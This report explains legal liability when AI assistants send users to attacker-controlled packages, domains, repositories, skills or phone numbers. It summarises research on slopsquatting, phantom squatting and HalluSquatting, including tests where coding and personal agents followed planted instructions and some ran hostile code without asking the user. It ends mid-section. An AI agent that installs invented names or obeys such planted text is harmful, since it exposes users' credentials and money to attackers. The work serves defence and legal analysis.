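# Liability when an AI system directs users to a resource an attacker controls

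## How an AI answer can lead to an attacker's page or package

People ask AI systems for software packages, web addresses, code repositories and telephone numbers. Some of the answers are wrong, and sometimes an attacker controls the resource the user is sent to. A user who follows such an answer can lose money, passwords or control of a computer. The law then has to decide whether the loss falls on the attacker, the service that let the attacker take the name, the company behind the AI system, the company whose brand the attacker imitated, or the user. Attackers are often anonymous, abroad or out of money, so the law usually has to consider the other parties too. The outcome depends largely on how the loss came about. An attacker can take a name that an AI system gives by mistake because most names on the internet go to whoever asks first.

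### Names that anyone can claim

A package is ready-made code that programmers reuse. They install it by typing one command with its name, which downloads it from a public service called a package registry. The two largest registries are PyPI, for the programming language Python, and npm, for JavaScript. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *Package Hallucinations*, describe uploads to these registries as anonymous and lightly supervised. According to Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, publishing requires only an email address, and neither registry reviews a first upload. PyPI's *Name Retention* policy lets the first owner of a name keep it even if a much better-known project of the same name appears later, although PyPI does remove malware. npm's *Dispute Resolution* policy forbids publishing a package merely to reserve its name, but npm does not scan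 for violations.

A domain is the part of a web address that identifies the site, such as example.com. A domain registry runs an ending such as .com, and companies called registrars sell names under it. ICANN, the organisation that accredits registrars, calls the buyer the registrant in its *Domain Name Registration Process* (2023). Here too, the first applicant gets the name. According to *How do disputes about domain names get resolved?*, a guide from CENTR, the association of Europe's national domain registries, registries generally do not assess whether the applicant has any right to the name. The exceptions are names that national law blocks and names that registries reserve for government bodies.

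A wrong web address is dangerous when nobody owns its domain yet, because an attacker can register it. If a model instead gives a wrong page on a bank's real domain, the visitor sees the bank's own error message. About half of the dead addresses that Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected for *Phantom Squatting* (2026) were harmless in this way.

A repository stores source code and its history on a service such as GitHub. Its address combines the owner's account name and the project's name. People remember the project and forget the owner, so an assistant given only the project's name has to supply the owner's name. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, found that the models they tested got the owner wrong for 92% of recently popular projects. If no account has the wrong owner's name, an attacker can often register it,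 because GitHub gives out account names first come, first served.

Skill names are the newest kind of name an attacker can exploit. A skill is a small bundle of plain-language instructions that teaches one task to an AI agent, which is an AI system that acts by itself, for example by installing software or opening web pages. Anthropic published the standard for skills in December 2025, and OpenAI adopted it within weeks. *Skills That Don't Exist* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that one catalogue, SkillsMP, lists more than 1.7 million skills and that another, ClawHub, accepts uploads from accounts a week old. Because an agent follows a skill's text, a malicious skill can cause harm through ordinary sentences, with no program code for a virus scanner to find.

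Telephone numbers work differently, because an attacker can use any number as long as enough web pages attribute it to a well-known company.

### From question to loss

An AI answer can lead to a loss when it includes a name, an attacker registers that name, and the user then visits the page or installs the package under it. The user's question is usually routine, such as a request for code that reads a certain file format or for a bank's login page. The model composes its reply from patterns in its training text and doesn't check whether names are real unless it is connected to a search tool or a list of real names. Names follow conventions, so a made-up one can look just like a real one. Here, a hallucinated name is an identifier that a model produces but that doesn't belong to anything legitimate.

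A hallucinated package or domain name does little harm while nobody has registered it, because the installation fails or the browser finds no site. But an attacker who knows that a model tends to produce the name can publish malicious code under it, or register the domain and put up a fake login page. The attacker never has to contact the victim or the AI company. The attack depends on the model giving the same wrong name to later users, which models often do.

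Once an attacker registers the package name, the command that used to fail succeeds. Spracklen and colleagues point out that this defeats the most natural safeguard, checking that the package exists. The attacker can also surround the package with convincing documentation. A hostile package can run its code during installation, with the programmer's permissions, whereas a false login page takes nothing until the visitor types something in. Unit 42 considers agents the more serious target because an agent that fetches an address and acts on the response may give away secrets without any person making a decision.

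In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, describes a chain of this sort that ended before any loss occurred. In October 2025 somebody added 47 AI-written skills to a public repository. At least two of them told agents to run an npm package that had never existed and whose name blended the names of two real packages. Other people copied the files without checking, and by January 2026 the instruction was in 237 repositories. Eriksen then claimed the name and published a harmless placeholder. It was downloaded about 74 times on the first day, which is the usual automatic traffic from mirrors and scanners. Downloads of a placeholder normally then drop to zero, but this one was downloaded one to four times a day over the next five days. Eriksen thinks these downloads came from agents following the skill files. Download counts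 can't confirm this, but the explanation fits.

### Three routes to the attacker

An attacker claiming a name that a model invented is only one way an AI answer can lead to a criminal, and Unit 42 recorded what appears to be a real case of it. On 8 March 2026, two models in the company's tests produced addresses under an unregistered domain that imitated a national postal service's online marketplace. On 31 March an attacker registered that domain and put up a site that collected card details. Files on the server showed that the attacker had used an AI coding assistant to build the site. Unit 42 concludes that the domain name also came from a model's naming habits, but the files don't prove this. Criminals have long been able to think of plausible brand names without AI, and in another of Unit 42's cases an attacker had registered a false domain for a bank in the United Arab Emirates eleven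 months before the models produced the same one. Unit 42 also doesn't trace any victim to an AI answer in its case studies.

In the second route, the model repeats hostile material that it found on the web, without inventing anything. The Washington Post's August article *Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025) describes how Alex Rivlin, who needed a shuttle to a cruise ship in Venice, searched Google for Royal Caribbean's customer service number. He called the one highlighted in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows with some search results. The scammer who answered knew the shuttle prices and pick-up points, had an explanation for each odd fee, and offered to waive the shuttle charge. Rivlin agreed to pay $768 and gave his card details. He became suspicious when he saw an unfamiliar company name on the charge, and two bogus charges followed the next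 day. He cancelled the card and got the charges reversed.

The Washington Post explains that scammers usually write on review sites and message boards that a number belongs to a company's help line, until software that looks for repeated information picks it up. The newspaper did not trace every step for this number, but its columnist and a search analyst, Mike Blumenthal, found Google and ChatGPT giving the same number for other cruise lines, including Disney and Princess. OpenAI replied that many of the pages ChatGPT had referenced seemed to be gone, and that its information takes time to update after a removal. Google said it had acted on several examples and was working on broader improvements for rarer queries. Rivlin mostly blamed the scammers and himself, while the columnist largely blamed Google.

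Android Authority's *Think twice about using numbers supplied by Google's AI Overviews* (2025) reported that several other users had reached scammers through numbers in the summaries. The trick is older than the summaries. In an earlier column on ordinary Google results, Ovide (2024) mentioned a man who called what a listing gave as the support line of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and lost $100,000 to an impostor. Attackers' web pages can enter an answer in the same way. In tests covered by Security Magazine, the AI search engine Perplexity gave researchers a link to a working phishing page, which imitates a real company to collect passwords.

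A model can also recommend a name that was once used for malware or that its owner has abandoned. Churilov found at least 23 package names that current models suggest even though registries had removed malware published under them. npm has put placeholders on 13 of these, which keeps attackers out. The other ten were on PyPI, where the packages are gone, and Churilov regards such names as natural targets for a second attacker. A domain can become available without any crime, because registrations are temporary. When an owner lets one lapse, a stranger can buy the name while old links, and models trained on old pages, still point to it. The fake domain of the Emirati bank, which had been used for nearly a year in a campaign to steal company logins, became available for registration again while Unit 42 was monitoring it.

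Each route leaves different evidence that someone could check before the user acts. A newly claimed hallucinated name has no record, so it passes filters that rely on reputation. A planted phone number differs from the one on the company's website. A name that once carried malware may have an entry in a public database of malicious packages, which is how Churilov found the 23.

### Slopsquatting and its older relatives

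Slopsquatting is registering a hallucinated package name to put hostile code under it. Unit 42 coined "phantom squatting" for the equivalent attack using hallucinated web domains. Two older attacks on package registries look similar, and Churilov distinguishes them by where the wrong name comes from.

In typosquatting, the attacker registers a name one or two characters away from a popular package's and waits for a programmer to mistype. Dependency confusion, which the security researcher Alex Birsan publicized in 2021, needs no mistake by the programmer. Many companies keep private packages on their own servers. An attacker who learns the name of one publishes a package with the same name on the public registry, and a badly configured installation tool that checks both places fetches the attacker's package. In slopsquatting, the AI gives the programmer a wrong package name, so the attack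 can work even if the programmer types that name correctly and the company's tools are properly configured.

These categories can overlap. Of the 104 hallucinated names that all five models in Churilov's tests produced, 54 differed by one character from the name of a registered package. A malicious package under one of those names would catch both people who mistyped the real name and people who relied on an AI's answer, and it could be hard to tell afterwards which kind of victim had installed it.

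### The parties and three invented cases

Yuan and colleagues, writing about security, consider only the agent, the registry, the victim and the attacker. A dispute over money involves more parties because an agent cannot pay damages, but the company behind it can. That company is the developer, which trains the AI model or runs the AI service. A deployer builds its own application on another company's model. The brand owner is the company whose name the attacker imitates.

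This report uses three invented cases. In the package case, a programmer at a small firm asks a coding assistant how to convert a batch of files. The answer includes a command that installs a package whose name the model hallucinated. An attacker had published hostile code under that name three weeks earlier. The programmer runs the command without looking the package up. The code copies the firm's banking passwords, and the attacker uses them to take $200,000. The registry had accepted the upload automatically and had received no complaint about it. The assistant's developer knew that its model sometimes produces names of packages that do not exist, but had never come across this name. The programmer had seen the notice under the chat window that answers may contain mistakes. The name does not imitate any company's product, so no brand owner is involved.

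In the login case, a consumer asks a chatbot where to log in to a bank account. The chatbot answers without searching the web and gives an address that contains the bank's name but has never belonged to the bank. An attacker bought the domain a month ago and built a copy of the bank's page there. The consumer types in a password and a one-time code and loses $8,000. Neither the registrar nor the registry compared the name with the bank's. The bank had not bought the domain and did not know about the copy. The developer knew that its model gets some web addresses wrong but did not know about this error. Its chatbot carried the same general notice about mistakes.

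The agent case is the same as the package case, except that the programmer gives the whole job to an AI agent and has switched off the setting that makes it ask before installing anything. The agent produces the hallucinated name and installs the package, and no person reads the name until after the $200,000 is lost. The developer made that setting optional and knew that customers let the agent work unattended. In all three cases, a single company trains the model and runs the service, so there is no separate deployer.

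### Four legal notions

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonable person or company would have done, and thereby caused a loss that the law compensates. The outcome depends heavily on what the defendant knew or could have found out, and on how burdensome the omitted precaution would have been.

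Strict liability does not require carelessness. In the standard example, a buyer injured by a defective product must prove the defect and the harm it caused, but not that the maker was careless. The distinction from negligence is less clear in practice, because many American courts apply tests close to negligence to faulty designs and missing warnings.

An intermediary is a service that carries or hosts what others supply, such as a web host or a discussion forum. The law often protects it from liability for that material because nobody can inspect millions of uploads in advance. In the European Union, a host keeps this protection only if it acts once it learns of something unlawful, while US law mostly has no such condition.

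Pure economic loss is money someone loses without being injured or having their property damaged. Suppose a digger cuts a power cable that supplies two factories. A factory whose machines burn out can claim for the machines, but one that only loses a day's sales usually cannot claim for the sales. Courts in the United States and England are reluctant to award such losses in negligence between strangers, though they make exceptions, some of them for people who relied on careless advice. The victims in the three invented cases suffer only pure economic loss.

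## How predictable the invented names are, and what companies have been told

In a negligence claim, a court usually asks whether a reasonable company in the defendant's position would have foreseen this kind of harm. If not, the defendant normally had no duty to guard against it. Actual knowledge strengthens the claim, because a company that was warned can hardly claim it was unaware of the danger. A separate legal question is how much foresight matters when a criminal does the final damage.

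A developer's liability for hallucinated names depends a lot on how specific its knowledge was or could have been. A developer that knows only that its model sometimes makes up names can warn users. If it also knows which names the model makes up repeatedly, it can block them or watch for someone claiming them. The developers in the package case and the login case knew only that their models sometimes made up names. Since 2024, researchers have measured how much more a developer could find out, and some have reported their results to the companies.

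### Package names

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) provided the baseline that later work uses. The researchers tested 16 models on about 19,200 Python questions each, and 14 of those models on about as many JavaScript questions. Half of the questions came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and a model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers collected package names from the installation commands in each answer, and also asked the model which packages its code needed and which would help with the original question. They counted a name as hallucinated if it was missing from the full lists of packages on PyPI and npm in January 2024.

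The models named packages 2.23 million times, and 19.7% of those mentions were of packages that did not exist. The commercial models, all from OpenAI, averaged 5.2%, and the freely downloadable ones 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%. An earlier test by the security researcher Bar Lanyado found rates of 24.2% for GPT-3.5 and 22.2% for GPT-4, compared with 5.76% and 4.05% in this study, so the estimate depends heavily on the prompts and the counting method. Only 7% of the answers contained an installation command that the model had written unprompted. Most of the names counted therefore came from answers to the researchers' follow-up questions, whereas the programmer in the package case received the command straight away.

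For foreseeability, repetition matters more than the overall rate of invented names. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 questions that had produced a hallucinated name and asked each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never came back. A developer has little chance of catching a name that appears once, but both the developer and an attacker can find a name that comes back every time if they ask the right question. Three of the four models the team examined more closely could also tell their own hallucinated names from real ones more than 75% of the time when asked directly.

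The names were hard to guess without asking a model. Only 13.4% of the hallucinated Python names were within two characters of a real package's name, and almost half differed by six characters or more. Most of the hallucinated names (81%) appeared in only one model's output, so in 2024 a company that studied a competitor's model would have learned little about which names its own would invent.

Churilov repeated the test in April 2026, using the same questions on five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The current figures come from the paper's fourth version, published in November 2026. Earlier versions gave hallucination rates of 4.62 to 6.10% and a list of 127 names that all five models invented. Churilov has replaced those figures, but they still circulate, for example in a conference talk summary published by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026).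 The earlier versions relied on old package lists and counted some correct code as wrong. In Python, the name used to load a package can differ from the name used to install it, and the old method treated many loading names that differed as invented packages. The correction lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

For the new version, Churilov checked each suspicious name against the live registries by two methods, in two rounds on consecutive days. A name counted as hallucinated if no package of that name existed when the model produced it. Between 3.6 and 5.0% of the models' package mentions were hallucinated. The share of answers containing at least one hallucinated name ranged from 2.2% for the best model to 3.4% for the worst. The best model of 2026 did about as well as the best of 2024. The gap between commercial and freely downloadable models had disappeared, although the test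 included only one freely downloadable model.

The five models have 104 invented names in common, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These are under 5% of the 2,282 distinct hallucinated names in the data, but Churilov's counts imply that they account for about 42% of all hallucinated mentions. A short list would therefore cover a large part of the problem, at least for questions like these. Churilov offers two explanations for the overlap. One is that web tutorials often call a package by an informal name, and every company trains on much the same tutorials. The other is that models apply naming conventions too broadly, combining parts of names in ways that the real packages don't follow. The registries block some of the 104 names, so outsiders can't claim those.

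Listing the names a model invents costs little. Usage charges for Churilov's pipeline were an estimated $1,160 for all five models, including about $94 for the OpenAI model and $11 for the DeepSeek model. A developer could run the same 40,000 questions through its own model for less than it charges customers, which makes it difficult to argue that nobody could have known about a name on the list. That argument still holds for rarer names, because users ask about far more subjects than 40,000 questions can cover. If the name in the package case came up only in reply to an unusual request, running these questions would probably not have revealed it.

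An accident allowed Churilov to measure how often somebody claims a hallucinated name. On 29 April 2026 Churilov sent the list of shared names privately to PyPI's security team and to the security company Socket. The next day Churilov put the list in a public archive by mistake, and it stayed there until 7 November. By then 25 of the 2,282 hallucinated names, about 1%, had been claimed, including one of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones. In the main comparison, which matched published names with similar unpublished ones, none of 87 published names and two of 101 unpublished ones had been claimed.

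Publication had no detectable effect, but the test was small. It could reliably have detected only an increase from 1% to about 10.5% or more, and the public archive recorded only 20 downloads. One of the 25 packages carried malware, which npm removed. Two were empty, and Churilov did not look inside the other 22. Some of those may belong to researchers or defenders who wanted to keep attackers out.

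A developer sued in the package case would argue that one confirmed attack among 2,282 names in half a year is a small risk for any single name. The user's lawyer would answer that the developer's model gives millions of answers, and that the risk is much easier to see for some names, most clearly the 23 or more that had hosted malware before, which anyone can look up in a public database. Courts can call a harm foreseeable even if it was unlikely, but they weigh its likelihood when deciding how much care the defendant should have taken.

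The rates describe five leading models during one week in April 2026. The questions have been public since January 2025, so the models may have been trained on some of them, in which case the true rates would be higher. Smaller models do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some of them very small. One, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen, produced 48,330 hallucinated mentions out of 100,896. A company that builds a coding assistant on a small free model to save money accepts an error rate several times that of the leading models, and can read about the difference before choosing.

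### Web addresses

The evidence on web addresses is thinner, and the two main studies come from companies that sell protection against the problem. The older is *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, published in July 2025 by Netcraft, which finds fraudulent websites and has them taken down. Netcraft asked models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands, wording the questions as an ordinary customer would, for example one who had lost a bookmark. Of the 97 different domains in the answers, 64 belonged to the right brand, 28 were unregistered, parked or without active content, and five belonged to unrelated businesses.

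Netcraft's figures do not support its conclusion that more than one user in three could end up at a site the brand doesn't own. The 34% is a share of different domains, so a wrong domain that came up once counts as much as a right one that came up many times. Netcraft does not report how often each domain appeared, and the share of wrong answers could be much lower. An attacker also could not simply have registered all 28 domains, because the parked ones already had owners. Netcraft does not appear to have published a retest on newer models.

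Netcraft observed that credit unions and regional banks fared worse than global companies, which it attributes to how rarely they appear in training text. In the login case, the developer therefore had more reason to expect a wrong address if the consumer's bank was a small one.

For a far larger study, reported in July 2026, Unit 42 sent 685,339 prompts about 913 brands to two models and collected 2.1 million web addresses, of which about 37% were dead. Unit 42 doesn't name the models but describes both as small, low-cost versions released in April and June 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the stronger models of late 2026. Unit 42 also wrote the prompts to exploit known weaknesses, such as a model's readiness to accept a false premise. Some asked for an administrator's dashboard or a payment test site, which an ordinary customer would never look for. A consumer who asks for a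 login page would probably get a hallucinated address much less often. Unit 42's parent company sells web filtering and AI security products, which the report recommends.

Its headline figure of about 250,000 unregistered domains does not fit its own breakdown of the 809,455 dead addresses. In 49.7% of them, the model had made up a page on a real domain. In another 39.5%, it had made up a subdomain, a prefix that only the domain's owner can create, like the "shop" in shop.example.com. By Unit 42's own definition, the domains in both groups already exist. Only the remaining 10.8%, about 87,630 addresses, were on unregistered domains. Unless Unit 42 explains the difference, its data support at most 87,630 unregistered domains, and probably fewer because several addresses can share a domain, though attackers would still have many to choose from.

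According to the same report, threat databases already listed 13,229 of the addresses, or 0.61%, as malicious when the models produced them, and about two thirds of those led to malware. A developer could have caught the listed addresses without any prediction by checking its model's answers against such a database.

Unit 42 also put the unregistered domains on a watch list. It reports flagging some of them 18 to 51 days before attackers registered them, although the individual cases it describes range from 23 to 51 days. In the 51-day case, the models produced addresses on 18 February 2026 under a domain that looked like one for a national postal service's app. The domain came up in five combinations of model and setting. An attacker registered it on 10 April and used it to offer a fake Android app. Two more domains imitated online betting companies. One person or group registered them within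 18 minutes of each other, 45 and 40 days after Unit 42 had flagged them.

Unit 42 does not say how many of its watched domains attackers later registered, so readers cannot tell whether a handful of matches is more than chance. Criminals may also have thought of the names without a model, but that matters less for foreseeability. A consumer who gets a fake login page from a chatbot suffers the same loss wherever the attacker found the name. Somebody with access to the developer's model could have had that name on a list weeks earlier, and this counts against the developer. The developer's best reply is that the list would have held tens of thousands of domains, nearly all of them harmless at the time.

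### AI agents

The closest evidence for the agent case comes from Spira and colleagues, who tested this kind of attack, which they call HalluSquatting, on code repositories and skills. Models got the owner wrong for 92% of recently popular projects but only 0.9% of famous projects that had existed since 2018 or earlier. The researchers believe this is because the models had seen the old projects in training and could not have seen the new ones. If so, the error is unusually easy to foresee, because every developer knows when its model's training data ends.

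An attacker can exploit a wrong name only if it is available to register. In 27% of 6,000 answers about the recent projects, the model gave an owner's name that nobody held on GitHub. Some assistants corrected the mistake by searching the web before they downloaded anything. One of them, Cursor CLI, found the right project 93% of the time when it searched and less than 1% of the time when it did not. It skipped the search in about a third of the runs, and whether it searched depended on the model and on how the user phrased the request.

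The researchers then claimed one of the wrong addresses themselves and asked six coding assistants to download the project, with 20 trials for each attack. The assistants followed the planted instructions in 20 to 65% of trials, for example by running a script that collected fake passwords from the researchers' own machine. Of 140 requests to install skills, 127 led to a name that nobody had taken. Three personal assistants, tested with different models, followed the planted instructions in 40 to 100% of trials, and some ran the hostile code without asking the user.

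The researchers ran only 10 or 20 trials for each combination, and their full test on coding assistants used a single project, chosen because it was popular and new. They published only harmless copies, so they did not test whether the malware scanners at GitHub or ClawHub would have stopped a real attack. They also studied repositories and skills, while the agent in the invented case installs a package. Churilov studied packages but not agents. Even so, a developer of agents would find it hard to argue that nobody could have expected a wrong name to lead to hostile code, because Spira and colleagues carried out every step with products that people were using.

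### Whether people act on wrong names

Foreseeability also depends on what users do with the AI's answer. If programmers always checked a package name before installing it, the AI's developer could reasonably expect them to catch its mistakes. To test whether programmers check, researchers have published harmless packages under hallucinated names and counted the downloads.

The best-known result comes from Lanyado's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*. According to Willison, Lanyado put 2,500 programming questions to several models and looked for invented names that kept recurring. One was huggingface-cli, which closely resembles the real installation command for a tool from the AI company Hugging Face. Lanyado claimed the name in early 2024 with a harmless package, which was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. Spracklen and colleagues add that other people's software came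 to depend on the package, which automatic scanners could not have caused.

The 30,000 downloads overstate how many people trusted a chatbot, because some came from mirrors and scanners, and one company's build system can fetch the same package many times a day. Some programmers may also have typed the name from memory, since it is so close to the real command. Eriksen's placeholder settled at one to four downloads a day. The two results differ too much for either to serve as a typical figure. Hugging Face's tool is popular, while Eriksen's package was useful only to people who had copied particular skill files.

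Few other researchers have run this experiment. Spracklen and colleagues decided against it because they thought it would mislead people and might break PyPI's rules, and Churilov claimed no names either. In *UTSA researchers investigate AI threats in software development*, Castañeda quotes Spracklen as saying that almost all the programmers who spoke to the team had noticed a package hallucination while coding, but had never considered that somebody could exploit one. If that is typical, many users know about the error but not the danger, and a general notice that answers may contain mistakes would not tell them much.

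Netcraft found victims of a related attack. An attacker had written a fake programming interface for the Solana blockchain that sent users' payments to his or her own wallet, and had promoted it with tutorials and dozens of repositories. At least five programmers copied the code into their own public projects, and some of those projects show signs of having been written with AI coding tools. Netcraft doesn't show that an AI system recommended the code to any of them, and the attacker had planted the name, so a model didn't have to invent it. None of the studies identifies a person who lost money through a hallucinated name.

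### What the companies answered

Spracklen and colleagues trace the idea that a coding model might recommend a hostile package to 2021, when the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex rated the risk as low. That assessment did not consider package names the model had made up. In 2024 Spracklen's team sent its findings on made-up names to OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral, and all four replied that they would consider the research for future models. The team keeps its full list of these names private and shares it with verified researchers on request. The team does not say whether the four companies received the list, so the safest reading is that they learned how common the problem was and that the names repeat.

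Spira and colleagues give the fullest record of companies' replies. They reported their agent attacks to the companies concerned between February and May 2026, mostly through bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding security flaws.

| Company | Reply in 2026 | What it answered |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 4 February | The risk comes from AI models and agents. Letting people create repositories under free names is expected behaviour, so the report is out of scope. |
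| Cline (coding assistant) | 4 March | Hallucination is a risk with any model. Cline will consider warnings or guardrails. |
| Cursor (coding assistant) | 23 March | No reward, because the programme excludes attacks that get an AI to follow untrusted instructions. |
| Google | 22 April | Google filed a bug with the product team, which will decide whether a fix is necessary. |
| OpenAI | 6 May | The content of model answers is out of scope unless it has a verifiable security impact on a covered service. |
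| OpenClaw (personal assistant) | 6 May | Out of scope, because a user who installs a skill has chosen to trust it. |
| Anthropic | 7 May | The programme excludes hallucinations, and the applications belong to other companies. Anthropic named another address for reports on model behaviour, which had not replied. |
| xAI | 7 and 19 May | The programme excludes model issues. xAI's safety address then sent a standard acknowledgement. |
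| ClawHub (skill catalogue) | 16 May | Wrong names are a real supply-chain risk. ClawHub is considering reserving risky names and checking new ones more strictly, and says that its scans block malicious releases. |
| NanoClaw (personal assistant) | 23 May | No vulnerability, because NanoClaw confines each agent so that an attack cannot spread to the rest of the computer. |

Most of the companies placed the problem outside their own programme. Several of their reasons are valid but incomplete. GitHub can't know which free names a model will produce, and Anthropic doesn't control how another company's assistant downloads code. OpenClaw's reason is weaker because it depends on the user having chosen the skill, when the researchers had shown that the assistant installs a skill the user never asked for. The three companies also passed the problem to others, with GitHub pointing to the AI models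 and agents, Anthropic to applications built by others, and OpenClaw to the user.

When the staff of a bug bounty programme close a report as out of scope, they are deciding that it doesn't earn a reward, not whether the danger is real. The company has still received the report, so a claimant could use these replies as dated proof of notice. ClawHub's reply would be the most useful to a claimant, because in it ClawHub accepts the risk in writing and lists precautions it could take. Companies therefore have an incentive to send form letters, since candid replies give future claimants better evidence. Courts can reduce this problem by giving companies credit for what they did next.

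The reports described wrong repository owners and skill names, so a developer could argue that they gave no warning about bank login pages. They also described a type of error, but the developer in the package case would still not have known the particular name that the attacker had claimed. Not knowing the name is a strong argument where the legal test is whether a company knew of a specific unlawful item, as it is for hosts under European law. It is a weaker argument in negligence, where knowing the type of danger is often enough to require reasonable precautions.

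OpenAI has the longest record of notice among the developers. Its Codex paper discussed a related risk in 2021, Spracklen's team wrote to it in 2024, and Spira's team reported to its bounty programme in 2026 and also told security engineers who work there. This record does not show that OpenAI ignored the warnings. In Churilov's test, OpenAI's model had the highest rate of invented names per package mention of the five models, at 5.02%. But it was a small model running at its lowest reasoning setting, so it would be unfair to compare that rate with GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% in 2024.

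The package registry PyPI has also had notice. Its security team received Churilov's list in April 2026 and reviewed which of the names an outsider could claim. Churilov found no suitable way to tell npm, another registry, because its security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports and its support portal sent them to a bug bounty programme that did not suit academic research. Socket reviewed the npm names instead. Churilov plans to share model-specific results with the model makers. Unless that has happened, they know only what is in the paper, which leaves out any hallucinated name that somebody could still register.

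AI companies' notice that their models invent web addresses comes mostly from publicity. Neither Netcraft nor Unit 42 describes telling the companies whose models it tested, though Unit 42 shared its findings with the other security companies in the Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry group. The security press was covering the subject by the summer of 2026. SC Media's *Attackers exploit AI-hallucinated web domains through ‘phantom squatting’* (2026) appeared on 2 July, and Kovacs (2026), in *‘HalluSquatting’ Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*, covered the agent attacks on 10 July. A court could decide that a company running a chatbot for millions of people should have read such reports. Unit 42 withheld the names of the two models it tested, so their makers could say they did not know the findings were about their models. OpenAI could not say that about the Netcraft test,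 because Netcraft had named the GPT-4.1 family a year earlier.

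## Trademark and domain dispute law against the person who claimed the name

The person who claimed the name is a more obvious defendant than the developer. For web domains, trademark owners have had two special remedies since 1999. The Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy (UDRP) provides an arbitration-like procedure for taking over an abusive domain. The Anticybersquatting Consumer Protection Act (ACPA), a US statute, lets them sue in federal court. Both target cybersquatting, which means registering a domain to exploit someone else's trademark. A trademark is a word or sign by which buyers recognise one business's goods or services. In the United States and some other countries, a business can acquire one simply by trading under it.

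### What the UDRP requires

The UDRP applies by contract, because anyone who registers a domain under .com or another general ending must accept it. Many national endings use the same or similar rules. The trademark owner files a complaint, the registrant has 20 days to answer, and a panel of one or three independent experts decides from the written submissions. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, designed the procedure and has handled more than 80,000 cases.

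Under ICANN's *Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy*, the complainant must prove three things:

1. The domain is identical or confusingly similar to a trademark in which the complainant has rights.
2. The registrant has no rights or legitimate interests in the domain.
3. The registrant registered the domain in bad faith and is using it in bad faith.

Earlier decisions don't bind panels, but WIPO publishes a summary of how panels usually decide. The current edition, Overview 3.1, refers to more than 1,400 decisions.

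Confusing similarity is the easiest part to prove. If the trademark is recognisable in the domain, adding other words or misspelling the mark doesn't help the registrant. Many hallucinated domains fit this test because they combine a brand name with an ordinary word such as "login". The complainant must own the mark when it files, and a pending application doesn't count. A national registration from any country is normally enough. Owners of unregistered marks must show that the public connects the name with them.

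A registrant can establish a legitimate interest by showing, for example, that they were running a genuine business under the name before hearing of the dispute. The complainant only has to make an initial case that no such interest exists, and the registrant must then produce evidence. According to WIPO, phishing can never create a legitimate interest.

Bad faith usually depends on whether the registrant chose the domain because of the complainant's mark. Under WIPO's summary, panels may presume bad faith from the registration alone when the domain closely resembles a well-known mark, particularly an invented word. Imitating the complainant's website and giving false contact details are further evidence. Buying domains to resell at a profit is acceptable as long as the buyer isn't targeting a trademark owner.

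Under the UDRP, the complainant must prove that the domain was both registered and used in bad faith. CircleID's *Building a Case for Cybersquatting Under the UDRP* (2017) notes that comparable systems, including the ACPA, require only one of the two. Hogan Lovells' *Domain Name News* (2025) describes a complaint that failed on this requirement. A singer in a Fleetwood Mac tribute band had registered the band's domain in 2016 with the band's agreement. After she left in 2025, the domain redirected to adult entertainment for a time and was later offered for sale at $3,000. The panel found bad-faith use but rejected the complaint because nothing suggested bad faith in 2016.

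### What the ACPA adds

The ACPA makes a person liable to a trademark owner for registering, trafficking in or using a domain with "a bad faith intent to profit" from the mark. The domain must be identical or confusingly similar to a mark that was already distinctive when the person registered the domain. Famous marks get slightly wider protection.

To decide whether a registrant acted in bad faith, courts weigh nine factors listed in the statute, and may consider others. Four favour the registrant: owning a trademark in the name, being known by it, having used the domain for genuine business, and making fair or noncommercial use of the mark on the site. Four count against the registrant: intending to divert the mark owner's customers in a way that could harm its goodwill, offering to sell a domain never used for genuine business, giving false contact details, and acquiring multiple domains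 that the registrant knows resemble other people's marks. The ninth is how distinctive and famous the mark is. A court can't find bad faith if the registrant reasonably believed that the use was fair or otherwise lawful.

Under the ACPA, bad-faith use is enough, so someone who registered a domain innocently can still be liable. In *DSPT International v. Nahum* (2010), an employee of a clothing company had registered a domain for the company's website. After leaving, he kept it to pressure the company into paying commissions he said it owed him. A federal appeals court upheld a jury's $152,000 award against him. A UDRP panel that followed the reasoning in the tribute band's case would probably have let him keep the domain.

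| | UDRP | ACPA |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | WIPO has long charged $1,500 for up to five domains and one panelist, or $4,000 for three panelists. Lawyers cost extra. | The filing fee is a few hundred dollars, but lawyers in a contested case can cost tens of thousands or far more. |
| Speed | About two months, then ten business days in which the registrant can go to court | Months if nobody defends the claim, often more than a year otherwise. In urgent cases a judge can issue a temporary order within days. |
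| Remedy | Transfer or cancellation of the domain | Transfer, forfeiture or cancellation of the domain, and money. Instead of proving its losses, the owner can choose an award of $1,000 to $100,000 per domain. |

When the registrant is anonymous or outside the court's reach, the Anticybersquatting Consumer Protection Act lets the trademark owner sue the domain itself in the district where its registry or registrar is located. The .com registry is in Virginia, so an American court can usually take a .com domain away from a foreign attacker. The trademark owner can recover only the domain in such a suit, not money.

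For a hallucinated domain, transfer is a much better remedy than cancellation, because a cancelled domain goes back on sale and the model may keep recommending it. In a review of the UDRP, WIPO and a trade association for domain investors considered permanent cancellation and a faster track for some cases. Hogan Lovells reports that they concluded both ideas need further study.

### The login case

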